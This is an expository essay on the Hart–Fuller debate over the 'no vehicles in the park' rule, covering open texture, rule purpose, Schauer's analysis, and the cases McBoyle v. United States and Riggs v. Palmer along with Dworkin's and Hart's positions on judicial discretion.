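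Thornton goes further and argues that Hart was writing about ordinary vagueness. "Vehicle" already had doubtful cases when Hart wrote, whereas nobody at present has trouble telling cats from other things. Thornton also points to Hart's endnote on open texture, which recommends Waismann but also the philosopher John Dewey and the legal theorist Julius Stone, who had both written about the generality and vagueness of legal rules. If Thornton is right, lawyers may not need Waismann's idea. Thornton quotes the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, who says that law contains so much actual vagueness that we need not worry about possible vagueness.

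Hart did not accept that he had changed the subject. In a 1991 letter to Bix, he wrote that by open texture he meant a feature of any language with general classifying terms, not something peculiar to statutes. In an interview three years earlier, though, he had spoken of the open-textured character of many legal rules. Thornton treats these remarks as inconsistent, but they need not be, because a rule written in open-textured words will usually be open-textured too.

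The 1961 chapter is confusing because it contains two theses, one about language and one about rules. The first is that general words have doubtful cases, as the roller skates illustrate. Thornton is right that this is mostly vagueness. The second is that rule-makers have not decided what they want in cases they have never considered. Hart introduces it as a reason that applies "apart from" our dependence on language. Marta Almeida, whose reading Thornton also discusses, takes this second thesis to be what Hart meant by open texture. On her account, the question about the toy car is whether it is a vehicle for the purpose of this rule.

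Almeida's reading fits the two handicaps better than Thornton's does. The electric wheelchair clearly meets the three-part definition of a vehicle, so the wording is not vague in that case. But the park authority has not decided whether it wants to keep wheelchairs out. More precise wording would not help, because the authority would still not have thought about them.

Bix connects this with Waismann by imagining a very careful drafter who spends many hours listing dozens of objects that might be vehicles and classifying each one. She would deal with roller skates and golf carts. The remaining cases would be ones she could not have foreseen, which are closer to Waismann's. A drafter in 1958, for instance, could hardly have listed a small robot that delivers groceries along the footpaths. The robot is much less strange than a gigantic cat, but it raises the same problem, because nobody had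 a reason to decide about it in advance.

Rules also differ from conversation, where loose use of a word seldom matters. If a friend pointed to a toy car and called it "that vehicle", Bix would find her usage quaint but would know what she meant. Whether the toy is really a vehicle becomes a pressing question only when a rule attaches a consequence to the answer, such as a fine.

Waismann had compared language with law himself. In a passage that both Bix and Thornton quote, he called a closed system of laws that could solve every conflict "a Utopian fantasy", and said that people usually notice gaps in the law only when particular events reveal them. He did not mention open texture there. He was using law to explain why grammar is incomplete, whereas Hart drew on language to explain law.

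### Where the core ends

Hart's account seems to need a boundary between the cases where a judge must apply the rule and those where she may choose, but Schauer accepts that this boundary is fuzzy. A version of the heap puzzle shows why. Suppose a long row of electric cars stands outside the park gate, each a centimetre shorter than the one before, from a full-sized car down to a palm-sized toy. Everyone agrees that the full-sized car is a vehicle and the toy is not, and the debatable cases lie somewhere between them. But a single centimetre can't plausibly turn a plain case into a debatable one, any more than it can turn a vehicle into something else. So "plainly a vehicle" is vague as well. We could add a class of cases that are not quite plain and not quite debatable, but that class would have unclear edges too. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

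This matters because Hart thinks a judge has a duty to apply the rule in the core but is free to choose in the penumbra. For some of the cars in the row, it will be unclear which position she is in, and she can't find out by measuring the car again. Judges may then disagree in good faith about whether they are applying the law or making it.

The objection doesn't remove the core. Hart's argument requires only that some cases are plain, and the full-sized car is still a plain case however we describe the middle of the row. The fuzzy boundary may also make little difference to how the judge works. In a doubtful case she will compare the car in front of her with the plain ones, whether or not she thinks she has a choice.

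Hart loses the clear division between applying a rule and choosing. Courts also have to give definite verdicts on cases that differ only by degrees. If the judge has to rule on every car in the row, she must at some point ban one and admit the next, with no good reason for drawing the line exactly there. The park authority could prevent this by banning electric cars more than a metre long, but it would then again be deciding cases before knowing what they involve.

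### Whether a rule settles even its plain cases

Another objection, from Wittgenstein, is that no rule can settle any case by itself. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the correct numbers up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he did before fits the instruction as he understood it, and the teacher can correct him only with more words and examples, which he may also understand in his own way.

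A driver could treat the park rule similarly. He might say that people have only ever used "vehicle" for things made before today, and that his car was made this morning. Past usage fits his reading as well as ours. The park authority could add a rule that "vehicle" includes new cars, but he could find an odd reading of that too. If this reasoning is sound, the core seems no more secure than the penumbra.

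Hart accepted the starting point, writing that a rule cannot step forward to "claim its own instances". In his view, the plain cases are the familiar ones that keep recurring and on which people's judgements generally agree. This is close to Wittgenstein's answer that following a rule is a shared practice and doesn't require interpreting the rule each time. The resemblance is unsurprising, since Hart named Wittgenstein as his strongest philosophical influence after J. L. Austin.

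Schauer uses baseball to show how such agreement works. Umpires in the American League and the National League used to call strikes differently under the same written rule, so the words alone did not determine what counted as a strike. Yet an American League umpire who used the National League's standard would have faced criticism or punishment. Within each league, the shared practice was stable enough for people to tell who was following the rule and who was breaking it.

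Bix discusses two traders who agree to write "cow" in their contracts when they mean a horse. Bix argues that the traders are using their own code, which leaves the English word as clear as before, though some legal theorists would say the example shows that the core meaning of "cow" is unstable. A word has a core for people who share a way of using it, as the people who read a park sign normally do.

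A sceptic can object that general agreement shows only what most people do, not that the odd driver is wrong. Hart had no proof that he is, but the law probably needs only that the driver can know what other people will count as breaking the rule, and he does. The core is, however, only as secure as that agreement. If visitors and park keepers came to use "vehicle" differently, as the two leagues did with "strike", the same sign could have different plain cases for each group.

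### Hart's later qualification

Hart qualified his account in the introduction to *Essays in Jurisprudence and Philosophy* (1983). According to Schauer, he accepted that the distinction between core and penumbra need not depend on a rule's language, and that a legal system could also base it on the rule's purpose or the rule-makers' intentions. Something that is plainly a vehicle in ordinary English might then fall outside the ban. This brought Hart somewhat closer to Fuller, whose *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) had replied to him that plain cases are plain only because we can see what the rule is for.

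On Schauer's reading, Hart conceded only that a legal system may, and perhaps should, use purpose in this way, not that it must. On this view, a country whose courts follow the words of a statute to a silly result still has law. Schauer also doubts that Hart would have let a judge set aside both the words and the purpose of a particular rule because she thought the result unjust.

The qualification partly answers Flores, since the law can now be clear even when its words are not. It doesn't help with the toy car, because the rule's purpose is unsettled there too. It also weakens Hart's 1958 argument that people could follow the rule because they agreed about what "vehicle" plainly covered. If the rule's purpose can take something that is plainly a vehicle out of the core, a visitor who reads the sign may have to know why the authority put it up to be sure what it forbids.

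## Fuller's war memorial and the man asleep at the station

Fuller's reply followed Hart's lecture in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review* and attacked a point that Hart had probably thought too obvious to defend. Hart had doubted whether the ban covers roller skates and aeroplanes, but not whether it covers cars. Fuller agreed that it covers cars, but denied that it was the meaning of "vehicle" that made this plain.

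### Why the car is an easy case

Fuller read Hart as claiming that "vehicle" has standard instances that stay the same in every ordinary context, and that a judge can apply the rule to them whatever the rule's purpose. On this reading, the judge needs to consider the purpose only when something like a tricycle falls in the penumbra. Fuller warned that a casual reader would miss this bolder claim about language and take Hart to be making only the point, already familiar to every lawyer, that some cases are easy and others hard.

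Fuller gave a different explanation of why the rule clearly covers a car. A park authority might ban vehicles to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there. A noisy car defeats both aims, and neither aim gives a reason to distinguish a Ford from a Cadillac. Because every likely purpose leads to the same answer, we reach it "without thinking" and suppose that we got it from the word "vehicle".

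Fuller claims that nobody can apply a rule without some idea of its purpose, even where its words seem plain, so a rule's core does not come from the meaning of its words alone. Rules still have a core on this view, but the explanation for it is different. Hart and Fuller give the same answer about the car, so that example can't test the claim. We need cases in which a rule's words and its purpose support different answers.

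### A truck on a pedestal

Fuller imagined that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think the memorial would be an eyesore, and they cite the ban on vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck falls within the core or the penumbra.

Either answer is awkward for Hart. If the truck is in the core, the rule excludes a silent, stationary object merely because English speakers call it a "vehicle". If it is in the penumbra, an ordinary truck falls outside the core because of what people plan to do with it, so the word "vehicle" can't fix the core by itself.

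The example works only if we know the purpose of the rule. If the rule is meant to protect quiet or safety, a truck on a pedestal does not undermine it. But if the authority banned vehicles to keep the park looking like open countryside, the residents who called the truck an eyesore would be right that it defeats the rule's purpose. The truck is therefore a hard case by Fuller's own test, because only some of the rule's likely purposes give a reason to exclude it, whereas all of them gave a reason to exclude the car.

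Schauer adds that the truck on its pedestal is arguably not a vehicle. One dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of conveyance, so an old tank displayed in a town with its moving parts welded fast might be only a former vehicle. Fuller's truck still runs, but the patriots would presumably remove the battery or the keys. If it then ceased to be a vehicle, the rule's words would not ban it and so would not conflict with the rule's purpose. Schauer thinks the doubt is small, since people talk of "disabled vehicles", but he prefers another of Fuller's examples that leaves less room for doubt.

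### Two men in a railway station

In that example, a statute makes it a misdemeanour, punishable by a five-dollar fine, to sleep in any railway station. Fuller expected readers to think at once of a tramp stretched out on a bench, snoring, while tired passengers have to stand. The police bring two men before the judge. One is a passenger who was sitting upright at three in the morning, waiting for a delayed train, when the officer heard him gently snoring. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and had obviously settled down for the night, but the officer arrested him before he fell asleep.

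Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law. He clearly thought not. The judge could read "sleep" in this statute to mean stretching out on a bench or floor as if to spend the night, whether or not the person fell asleep.

Schauer considers the sleeping passenger a sharper example than the truck. Sleep is a bodily state, so the word plainly covers the passenger, yet fining him would plainly be silly. The example supports the part of Fuller's claim about rules, since it shows that a case can clearly fit a rule's wording but fit its purpose poorly.

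The man with the blanket raises a different problem, because convicting him would extend a penalty beyond the rule's words, while releasing the passenger would spare someone they cover. He could say that he knew the rule and had stayed awake. Courts don't always hold that a criminal statute should punish only what it unequivocally forbids, and the appeal court in *Garner v Burr* put the statute's purpose first. A judge who followed that principle would have to acquit him of sleeping but could still release the passenger. She might convict him of attempting to sleep, if the law punished attempts at so minor an offence, but that would mean accepting that he had not slept. Fuller treats the two decisions as a pair, but his argument is much stronger for releasing the passenger than for convicting the man with the blanket.

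### A sentence about improvements

Fuller also argued that words lack a plain meaning until we know the purpose. Neither the truck nor the station shows this, so he used an unfinished sentence: "All improvements must be promptly reported to ..." He thought "improvement" in this fragment was "almost as devoid of meaning as the symbol 'X'". If the sentence ends with "the head nurse", we think of patients getting better, and if it ends with "the Town Planning Authority", we think of buildings. If it ends with "the Dean of the Graduate Division", we still can't tell what "improvement" means. But if the report goes to the chairman of a committee that deals with the parents of primary school children, the meaning is clear again.

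Fuller denied that knowing the general subject is enough. If we knew only that the sentence was about education, we couldn't tell whether the improvement was the teacher's or the pupil's. We settle on the pupil's by asking what the rule could be for, which we can answer because we know something about how schools deal with parents. The words also affect one another's meaning. An improvement must be something a person can report, and how detailed the report must be depends on why anyone wants it. Fuller complained that Hart's judge is like a library clerk who only has to decide where to shelve a book, whereas a real judge has to make the whole statute work.

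This example supports the boldest part of Fuller's claim, but he chose a word that favours his case. An improvement is always an improvement in something, and the fragment leaves out what. By contrast, a car is a vehicle whether "No vehicles in the ..." ends with "park", "playground" or "tunnel". Even "improvement" has some meaning on its own, since nobody could obey any version of the rule by reporting only things that had got worse.

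Hart also did not have to claim that each word carries its meaning on its own. Schauer cites a federal statute against wilfully obstructing the passage of the mail. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply to an officer who had arrested a mail carrier. The case was difficult because the sentence as a whole, rather than any single word, seemed to cover what the officer did, yet punishing him made no sense.

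### What the words contribute

Schauer's main reply is that Fuller's examples depend on the plain meaning that Fuller wanted to explain away. If a veterans' group had wanted to plant a bed of poppies as its memorial, nobody would have cited the ban on vehicles against it, because poppies are not vehicles. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle, and we know both of these facts before we ask what the rule is for.

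Schauer also argues that speakers of a language share rules of use that carry over from one context to another. Without these rules, we could not understand a new sentence. He says he could follow more of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, a subject he knew nothing about, than of a French provision on freedom of expression, which he knew much more about. Fuller had cited Wittgenstein to support the view that meaning shifts with context. Schauer answers that Wittgenstein was writing about how a community uses a word, not how one person uses it on one occasion.

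We often learn a rule's purpose from its words, too. Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, imagines a park rule that keeps out children, dogs, cars, trucks, radios and musical instruments but lets in cats and bicycles. A reader would conclude that the rule was meant to prevent noise, but she can work that out only if she already knows what the listed words mean.

These arguments defeat the claim that words mean nothing until we know the purpose, but Fuller does not need it. Schauer notes that Fuller may have meant that a legal system worthy of the name must offer some escape from absurd results, or that its judges must read rules in light of their purposes. Both are claims about how law should work, and both presuppose that words have a plain meaning, since otherwise there would be no absurd result to escape from.

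### Words, rule and decision

Much of the dispute goes away once we separate what the words mean, what the rule requires and what the official should do. Schauer draws much the same distinctions using a bus. Whether a bus is a vehicle is a question about English. Whether the rule excludes buses is a question about law, because a legal system need not treat a rule as covering everything its words cover. Even if the rule does exclude buses, an official may have the power to make an exception for a particular one.

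The truck on its pedestal is probably a vehicle in ordinary English. A court that reads rules by their purposes might hold that the ban doesn't cover memorials, while a court that follows the literal wording would hold that it does. Even if the ban applied, the park authority could give the patriots permission or amend the rule. So Hart and Fuller can both accept that the truck is a vehicle without concluding that it must go, and Fuller can still say that it should stay.

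An unclear rule differs from a clear rule that somebody overrides. A judge who wants to follow the rule doesn't know whether it covers roller skates, but she knows that the station rule covers the dozing passenger and wonders whether she should apply it. Schauer makes the point by comparing the truck with the exploding goldfinch. In cases like the truck, he writes, "our language does not fail us but our law does," whereas the goldfinch's explosion leaves us unsure what to call the creature.

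A case from Vermont shows the difference. In July 1986, a state senator named Hunter handed in his nominating petition three minutes after the statutory deadline of 5:00 p.m., and the county clerk, Jane Norman, refused to accept it. Hunter went to court, saying that her office had wrongly told him he had to deliver the petition in person and that he would otherwise have filed it earlier. Schauer reports that Hunter won, apparently because the state's Supreme Court had once held that a statutory timetable must give way when officials have misled someone who relied on them.

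The deadline was 5:00, so 5:03 was clearly late. Better drafting would not have helped, because the deadline was already precise. The clerk may also have been right to refuse a petition that the judge was right to accept, since judges had the authority to make an exception and she perhaps did not.

The distinction also affects the reasons officials give. A judge who says the passenger was not "really" asleep presents her decision as a fact about what the word means. Schauer criticises judges who disguise a choice as a matter of definition, because this makes it harder to ask how they made the choice and whether they could have decided differently.

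### Pushchairs and bicycles

Brian Tamanaha, an American legal theorist, began reading Schauer's article convinced that Hart was right and finished it siding with Fuller. In a review for Jotwell, he writes that a pushchair fits a standard definition of "vehicle" because it is a means of transporting people. If people first read the words literally and then corrected the result in light of the rule's purpose, they ought to notice the conflict, but it would not occur to any parent or police officer that the sign bans pushchairs. Tamanaha concludes that purpose has already shaped what we take the rule to cover. He suspects that this happened to Hart too. A bicycle easily fits the definition, and more people rely mainly on bicycles than on cars to get about, but Hart thought the case doubtful, perhaps because he knew that some parks allow cycling and others don't.

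The pushchair is a better argument for Fuller than the truck, because it would explain why some conflicts never occur to us. But it relies on a dictionary for the plain meaning of "vehicle". English speakers may not call pushchairs vehicles, in which case the words don't ban them and there is nothing for purpose to correct. Habit could also explain the example without purpose, since people are used to seeing pushchairs in parks and may never have thought about why the authority put up the sign.

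### When officials may set plain words aside

An official who may look past a rule's wording can release the passenger and admit the memorial, even if the drafters foresaw neither case. Schauer accepts that this is a gain, because rules work by keeping some facts out of consideration, and in a particular case those may be the facts that matter most.

Fuller himself described how the method can go wrong. Suppose a statute meant to promote health forbids the sale of absinthe. An official who believes that absinthe is wholesome might reason from that purpose that the statute directs everyone to sell and drink it. Fuller's safeguard was the statute's "structure", which depends partly on its relation to other rules and limits how creative a judge may be. He admitted that structure has a penumbra of its own. As Hart would have expected, the statute's words provide a simpler reason to reject the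 official's reading, since a ban on selling absinthe is not an order to sell it.

Purposes also have further purposes. Schauer supposes that the ban on vehicles serves peace and quiet, which in turn serves the pleasure of the town's residents. A local athlete who has won six Olympic gold medals comes home with a popular president who can't walk, and the park is the only suitable place for their motorcade. The motorcade would break the quiet but please the residents. If a rule's purpose may override its words, it is hard to see why a deeper purpose may not override the immediate one. An official who always went one step deeper would do whatever seemed best to her, and the rule would be only a rule of thumb. Courts can stop at the immediate purpose, as Schauer acknowledges, but that purpose then works as a rigid rule and will sometimes produce bad results too.

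Officials who enforce a rule's purpose instead of its words are also harder to predict. A driver can tell whether he is in a vehicle more easily than he can tell whether an official will decide that the ban is about noise, dirty air or accidents. An official with more to decide also has more chances to get it wrong. In Fuller's station example, the passenger is orderly, while the man he expects us to picture breaking the rule is a dishevelled tramp. An officer who enforces that rule's purpose has to judge which sleepers look like passengers, and may fine a shabby traveller with a valid ticket.

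Setting a rule's words aside also moves power from the people who make rules to the people who apply them. Schauer thinks Fuller described American courts well, because they often, though not always, do what the Supreme Court did in *Kirby*. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), however, the Court enforced the plain meaning of the Endangered Species Act to protect the habitat of a three-inch fish. The majority conceded that this would sacrifice a great public benefit and millions of dollars. Congress amended the Act the same year, so elected legislators rather than judges decided how to change it.

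Plain words can also protect people from a legislature's wider aims. Fuller imagined himself as a nonbeliever in a devout Protestant town that forbids golf on Sundays. He would find the ban annoying, but a law that made him attend church would be an affront, even though both laws might be meant to fill the churches. He suspected that positivists feared purposive interpretation mainly because it would push laws like the golf ban towards laws like compulsory churchgoing.

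Even so, the passenger may not deserve his fine. Larry Alexander, who wrote several articles with Schauer, discusses the problem in *In Tribute* (Kendrick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2026), a collection in Schauer's memory. Lawmakers can have good reason to make officials follow the rules even when they think the result is wrong, because officials who trust their own judgement may be mistaken too often. Yet an official who thinks it wrong to fine this passenger can be right. Alexander called this mismatch "the gap", and writes that neither he nor Schauer ever saw a way to close it. But how often officials are mistaken is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between a station constable at three in the morning and a court that has heard both sides.

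### What Hart can concede

Hart can accept that our grasp of "vehicle" draws on what we know about cars, parks and the usual reasons for rules, and that we learn little from "improvement" until we know who wants the report. He only has to maintain that a visitor who reads the complete sign at the park gate can tell, without further inquiry, that it covers some things. He can also allow, as he did in 1983, that a rule's purpose may exempt something that is plainly a vehicle, so that the truck is in the core of the word but outside the core of the rule.

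Hart can't accept that every application of a rule needs a fresh inquiry into its purpose. Schauer gives the example of a driver in a pickup truck, with his family and a picnic, who sees the "no vehicles" sign and turns round without having to find out whether the authority cares more about noise or accidents. Fuller could reply that the driver has a rough idea of both concerns. The example can't settle the matter, because the rule's words and every likely purpose lead to the same result. Hart and Fuller disagree only about cases where the words and the purpose conflict, and experimenters have since tested whether people follow the words or the purpose.

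Hart can consistently let purpose narrow a rule without letting it widen one. A court can excuse the dozing passenger because the statute was not aimed at people like him, and still refuse to fine the man with the blanket because he was awake. If purpose can only remove cases from a criminal rule, people can avoid punishment under it by not doing what its words cover, even if they don't know why the legislature passed it.

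## Two court decisions: the stolen aeroplane and the murderer's inheritance

Courts have had to decide whether purpose may widen a criminal rule or narrow a clear one. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the meaning of "vehicle" was unclear, and the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a law about stolen vehicles covered an aeroplane. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court had to decide whether a boy who had poisoned his grandfather could inherit under the old man's will. Everyone agreed what the words meant, and applied as written they would have given him the farm.

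### McBoyle's aeroplane

William McBoyle ran a commercial airport at Galena, Illinois. The federal appeal court's opinion in *McBoyle v. United States* (Phillips, 1930) sets out the evidence against him. In October 1926 he persuaded a pilot named Lacey to steal a Waco aeroplane from another Illinois airfield. McBoyle painted a new serial number over the old one, and Lacey flew it to Guymon, Oklahoma. The two men kept in touch by coded telegram. McBoyle admitted only to the telegrams, which he said were about liquor. A jury convicted him under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, and he faced three years in prison and a $2,000 fine.

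The Act punished anyone who moved a motor vehicle from one state to another knowing it was stolen. Its definition of "motor vehicle" listed automobiles, automobile trucks, automobile wagons and motorcycles, and ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, so the only question was whether it was a vehicle.

Phillips thought an aeroplane was a vehicle under the Act, and the appeal court upheld the conviction with one judge dissenting. Phillips noted that the Latin *vehiculum* could mean a ship as well as a carriage, and that one dictionary defined a vehicle as any means of transport in which something travels. He read the Act as covering motorboats too.

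The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that "vehicle" could cover things that move on water or in the air, but wrote that in everyday speech it "calls up the picture of a thing moving on land". His evidence, mostly from other statutes, was mixed. A general federal definition limited vehicles to transport on land, and the Tariff Act of 1930 excluded aircraft by name. But the Tariff Act of 1922, as Holmes acknowledged, had used the word for both land and air, and Congress passed the 1930 Act nearly four years after the theft. Researchers can now check his claim about everyday speech against old texts, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Corpus linguistics and the temporal difficulty in statutory interpretation* does.

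Holmes pointed out that aeroplanes were well known in 1919, although nobody had mentioned them in the congressional reports or debates. They were therefore not the kind of surprise Waismann had in mind, and a careful drafter could have covered them in two words.

### What the neighbouring words settle

Judges often interpret a doubtful word by looking at the words around it. One canon, or customary guide to interpretation, is *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind"), under which a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as those listed. McBoyle's lawyers relied on this canon because everything named in the Act travelled on the ground.

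Phillips accepted the canon but still upheld the conviction, because he took the kind to be self-propelled machines that carry people and goods, which includes aeroplanes. Holmes, who reasoned from the list without naming the canon, took the kind to be things that run on land. Cars, trucks and motorcycles have both features, so a judge can't tell from the list alone which feature matters. This is Hart's problem of deciding which resemblances are relevant, and it arises for lists as well as single words.

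Phillips also argued that Congress had already named every self-propelled land vehicle then known, so the general phrase would be redundant unless it covered more than land vehicles. But drafters often add such a phrase in case they have forgotten something or somebody invents a new kind of truck. The exception for vehicles that run on rails also supports Holmes's reading. If "vehicle" had been as broad as Phillips supposed, the Act would have covered ocean liners, and it would be odd for such an Act to exclude trains but not ships.

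The Act's purpose doesn't settle whether it covers aeroplanes. Congress presumably wanted to stop thieves from driving cars out of reach of the local police. An aeroplane can leave a state faster than a car can, but it is much harder to hide or sell.

### Fair warning

Holmes also gave a reason for acquitting McBoyle that holds even if the meaning of "vehicle" is uncertain. He thought the law should warn people what it will punish "in language that the common world will understand", though he admitted that a thief is unlikely to study the statute before he steals. A court should therefore not extend a criminal statute to aircraft just because a similar policy seems to apply, or because Congress would probably have chosen broader words if it had thought of aircraft.

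A closely related canon, the rule of lenity, gives the accused the benefit of the doubt if a criminal statute is still unclear after the court has tried to interpret it. The court can therefore acquit him without settling what the disputed word means.

Fair warning is a rather weak defence of McBoyle himself. A man who repaints a serial number knows that he is doing something illegal, and could at most say that he did not know it was a federal crime. Holmes's argument is better as a reason for courts to read all criminal statutes this way, to protect people who do try to obey them. It also leaves judges to decide how much doubt is enough. Phillips had almost no doubt when he interpreted the definition, and the owner of the chicken coop in *Garner v Burr* lost despite doubts about the word.

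### Precedent and amendment

After the Supreme Court ruled, other federal courts had to treat aeroplanes as outside the Act. A pilot who flew a stolen aeroplane into another state in 1935 would have had a clear defence that McBoyle lacked in 1926, although the wording of the Act was the same. Precedent can thus turn a doubtful case into a clear one, at least for the rule in question. The ruling did not settle whether aeroplanes were vehicles under any other statute.

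Several later courts have quoted what Holmes said about fair warning in the decision, in cases unrelated to aircraft. One was *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), in which a Californian motorist complained that drivers cannot tell when they have reached the legal blood alcohol limit. The limit was an exact number, so the complaint was not about vague words, and the court upheld the law.

Congress closed the gap in September 1945 by adding the words "or aircraft" after "motor vehicle" throughout the Act (U.S. Congress, 1945). It left the definition of "motor vehicle" unchanged and defined an aircraft as any contrivance for flight "now known or hereafter invented". The drafters plainly meant to include future machines, and their wording easily covers a modern drone. It is less clear whether it covers a hovercraft, which rides on a cushion of air a few inches above the ground.

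The amendment did not cover motorboats, but the current law applies to any "motor vehicle, vessel, or aircraft", as Now I Know's *How to Sell a Stolen Plane* reports. Amendment is the most democratic way to settle a doubtful case, but it is slow. The new wording came fourteen years after the ruling and applied only to later thefts.

### Elmer Palmer's inheritance

Francis Palmer, a farmer in northern New York, made a will in 1880 that left small sums to his two daughters and nearly everything else to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him. In 1882 Elmer, then sixteen, poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing the will. A jury convicted Elmer of second-degree murder, and the daughters sued to keep him from inheriting.

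They lost twice. In *Preston v. Palmer* (1887), Landon wrote for the intermediate court that New York law allowed Elmer to take the property, and that the legislature might like to change that law for future cases. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the New York Court of Appeals reversed the decision by five votes to two. Judge Robert Earl conceded that the statutes on wills, "if literally construed", gave the property to the murderer, but he had two reasons for not construing them literally.

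Earl argued that the legislators could never have intended this result. Following an old rule of interpretation, he imagined asking an upright and reasonable lawmaker whether the statute was meant to cover the case, and thought the answer was obviously no. He cited the law against drawing blood in the streets that Pufendorf had discussed, though in Earl's version a barber opens the vein.

Earl's other reason, which did not depend on what anyone had intended, was that general maxims of the common law control the effect of every statute and contract. One of these maxims forbids people to profit from their own wrongs. The US Supreme Court had recently refused to let a murderer collect on his victim's life insurance. Courts also set aside gifts in a will that the beneficiary obtained by fraud. Earl thought it would be strange if Elmer would have lost the farm for tricking his grandfather into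 leaving it to him but could keep it after killing him.

Judge John Clinton Gray dissented. He said he would gladly have agreed with the majority if the question had been one of conscience, but the legislature had listed the ways of revoking a will and had forbidden all others. Earlier courts had enforced such rules even in painful cases. In 1854 a New York judge upheld the will of an eighty-nine-year-old man who had wanted to leave more to his daughter. His son had charge of the will and had refused to hand it over. Gray also thought the majority was making a new will for Francis Palmer, who might not have wanted his daughters to have the farm. He objected too that the majority was adding to the punishment set by the criminal law.

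Earl answered the objection about punishment by saying that the court took away nothing Elmer owned and only stopped him from acquiring property by crime. This does not fully answer the objection, because under the statutes as written the property became Elmer's when his grandfather died. Gray's point about revocation is weaker, because Earl did not hold that the murder had revoked the will, and the court kept the will's provision for Elmer's mother in force.

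The judges drew opposite conclusions from the lack of a clause in New York law barring a killer from inheriting from his victim. French law had such a clause, and so did the code of Lower Canada, now Quebec. Landon took its absence in New York to mean that the law allowed the killer to inherit. Earl said that the legislators knew about the foreign codes and thought the common law made a clause unnecessary. The legislators may also never have considered the question.

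### Why the case was hard

Nobody in the case doubted that Francis Palmer had made a valid will or that Elmer was the grandson it named. The case was in the core of the rule, but the judges disagreed about whether they had to apply it. The fault lay in the law rather than its language, as Schauer said of the truck on its pedestal.

The case also doesn't fit Hart's account of unsettled aims very well. New York's legislators had overlooked murderers who inherit from their victims, just as the makers of the park rule had overlooked toy cars, but they would have needed little debate to decide that Elmer should not have the farm.

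The Court of Appeals later reached the same result in a different way. Meyer (2024), in *The Great Murdering-Heir Case*, describes how in 1896 it used its powers in equity, the branch of law that lets a court stop people from using their legal rights unfairly. A court can accept that the property passed to the killer under the will and then order him to hold it for somebody else. The rule about wills stays intact, and the exception is made through the court's order. Meyer thinks this is the most satisfactory solution in many ways, although later judges largely ignored it.

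### Dworkin's use of the case

Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, used *Riggs* to attack Hart's view that judges have discretion where the rules give no answer. He argued that law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or does not, so if a will needs three witnesses, a will with two is invalid. A principle gives a judge a reason that other reasons may outweigh. The principle Earl relied on can therefore still be part of the law even though the law sometimes lets people profit from their wrongs, as when a person who trespasses on land for long enough may come to own it.

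Dworkin then distinguished several meanings of "discretion". A sergeant ordered to pick his five most experienced men has weak discretion, because he must use his judgement but can still pick the wrong men. An official also has weak discretion if nobody can overrule her. A sergeant who may pick any five men he likes has strong discretion, because his orders set no standard for the choice. Dworkin accepted that judges have both weak kinds of discretion but denied that they have the strong kind. In his view, a judge who finds no rule that settles a case is still bound by principles and must work out what they require. He later argued that she should look for the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole, and that these will nearly always yield a right answer, even if lawyers still disagree about what it is.

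Dworkin also thought that Hart's theory had no room for principles. Hart held that the officials of a legal system share a "rule of recognition", a test for which rules are law, such as whether the legislature passed them. But nobody enacted the principle that people may not profit from their wrongs. Lawyers and the public came to accept it over a long time.

*Riggs* is good evidence that judges treat some principles as law and that a principle can defeat a clear rule. It is much weaker evidence that principles leave no gaps in the law, because the rules about wills had no gap to fill. In an early reply, *The Model of Principles*, Christie (1968) rejected both Dworkin's conclusion about discretion and the division between rules and principles on which he based it.

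The history of the case is also awkward for Dworkin. For the first thirty years after the decision, most American courts outside New York that faced the question refused to follow it. New York courts have now cited it many hundreds of times, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*. Elmer had gone to a reformatory instead of facing life in prison, and was free within about four years. Meyer suspects that the majority judges were reacting to his sentence, wanted to keep him from enjoying the farm as well, and chose principles that would produce that result.

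Meyer calls this a hypothesis, and judges with doubtful motives can still reach a sound decision. The other courts are a bigger problem for Dworkin's argument, because their judges also knew that people should not profit from their crimes, and most of them did not think this entitled a court to depart from a statute. Dworkin could answer that they were mistaken about the law. Their disagreement makes it hard to use *Riggs* as proof that there was a right answer, although it doesn't prove that there was none.

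### Hart's reply

Hart died in 1992, and two years later his editors published his unfinished reply as the *Postscript* to *The Concept of Law*. In it, Hart (1994) denies that a rule of recognition can refer only to plain facts such as how a law was passed. He had said long before that in some countries, including the United States, the ultimate tests of legal validity might include principles of justice. His theory can therefore count a principle as law if officials accept it as law.

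A review of the new edition, itself titled *The Concept of Law*, notes that Hart also rejected any sharp division between rules and principles. He argued from *Riggs* that if the principle about profiting from wrongs could outweigh the rule about wills, then that rule did not apply in the all-or-nothing way that Dworkin said rules do. This seems right, and it fits Hart's earlier remark that a rule that ends with "unless" is still a rule.

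Hart conceded nothing on discretion. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* quotes his view that the law is in places "indeterminate or incomplete", and that judges then have a "limited law-creating discretion". Adding principles to the law does not remove the need to choose, because in a hard case different principles may favour opposite sides. The judge must then decide which result is better, as a conscientious legislator would. Her power is narrower than a legislature's because she must give general reasons and can decide only the case before her.

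Dworkin had objected that it is unfair for a judge to make new law and apply it to something a person has already done. Hart replied that in a truly hard case there was no settled law for that person to rely on. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Hart*, a set of lecture notes, adds that people may have just as little warning if the judge decides by principle. Elmer's case supports this. A referee and three judges had told him that he could inherit, so a right answer that they all missed would have given him little warning.

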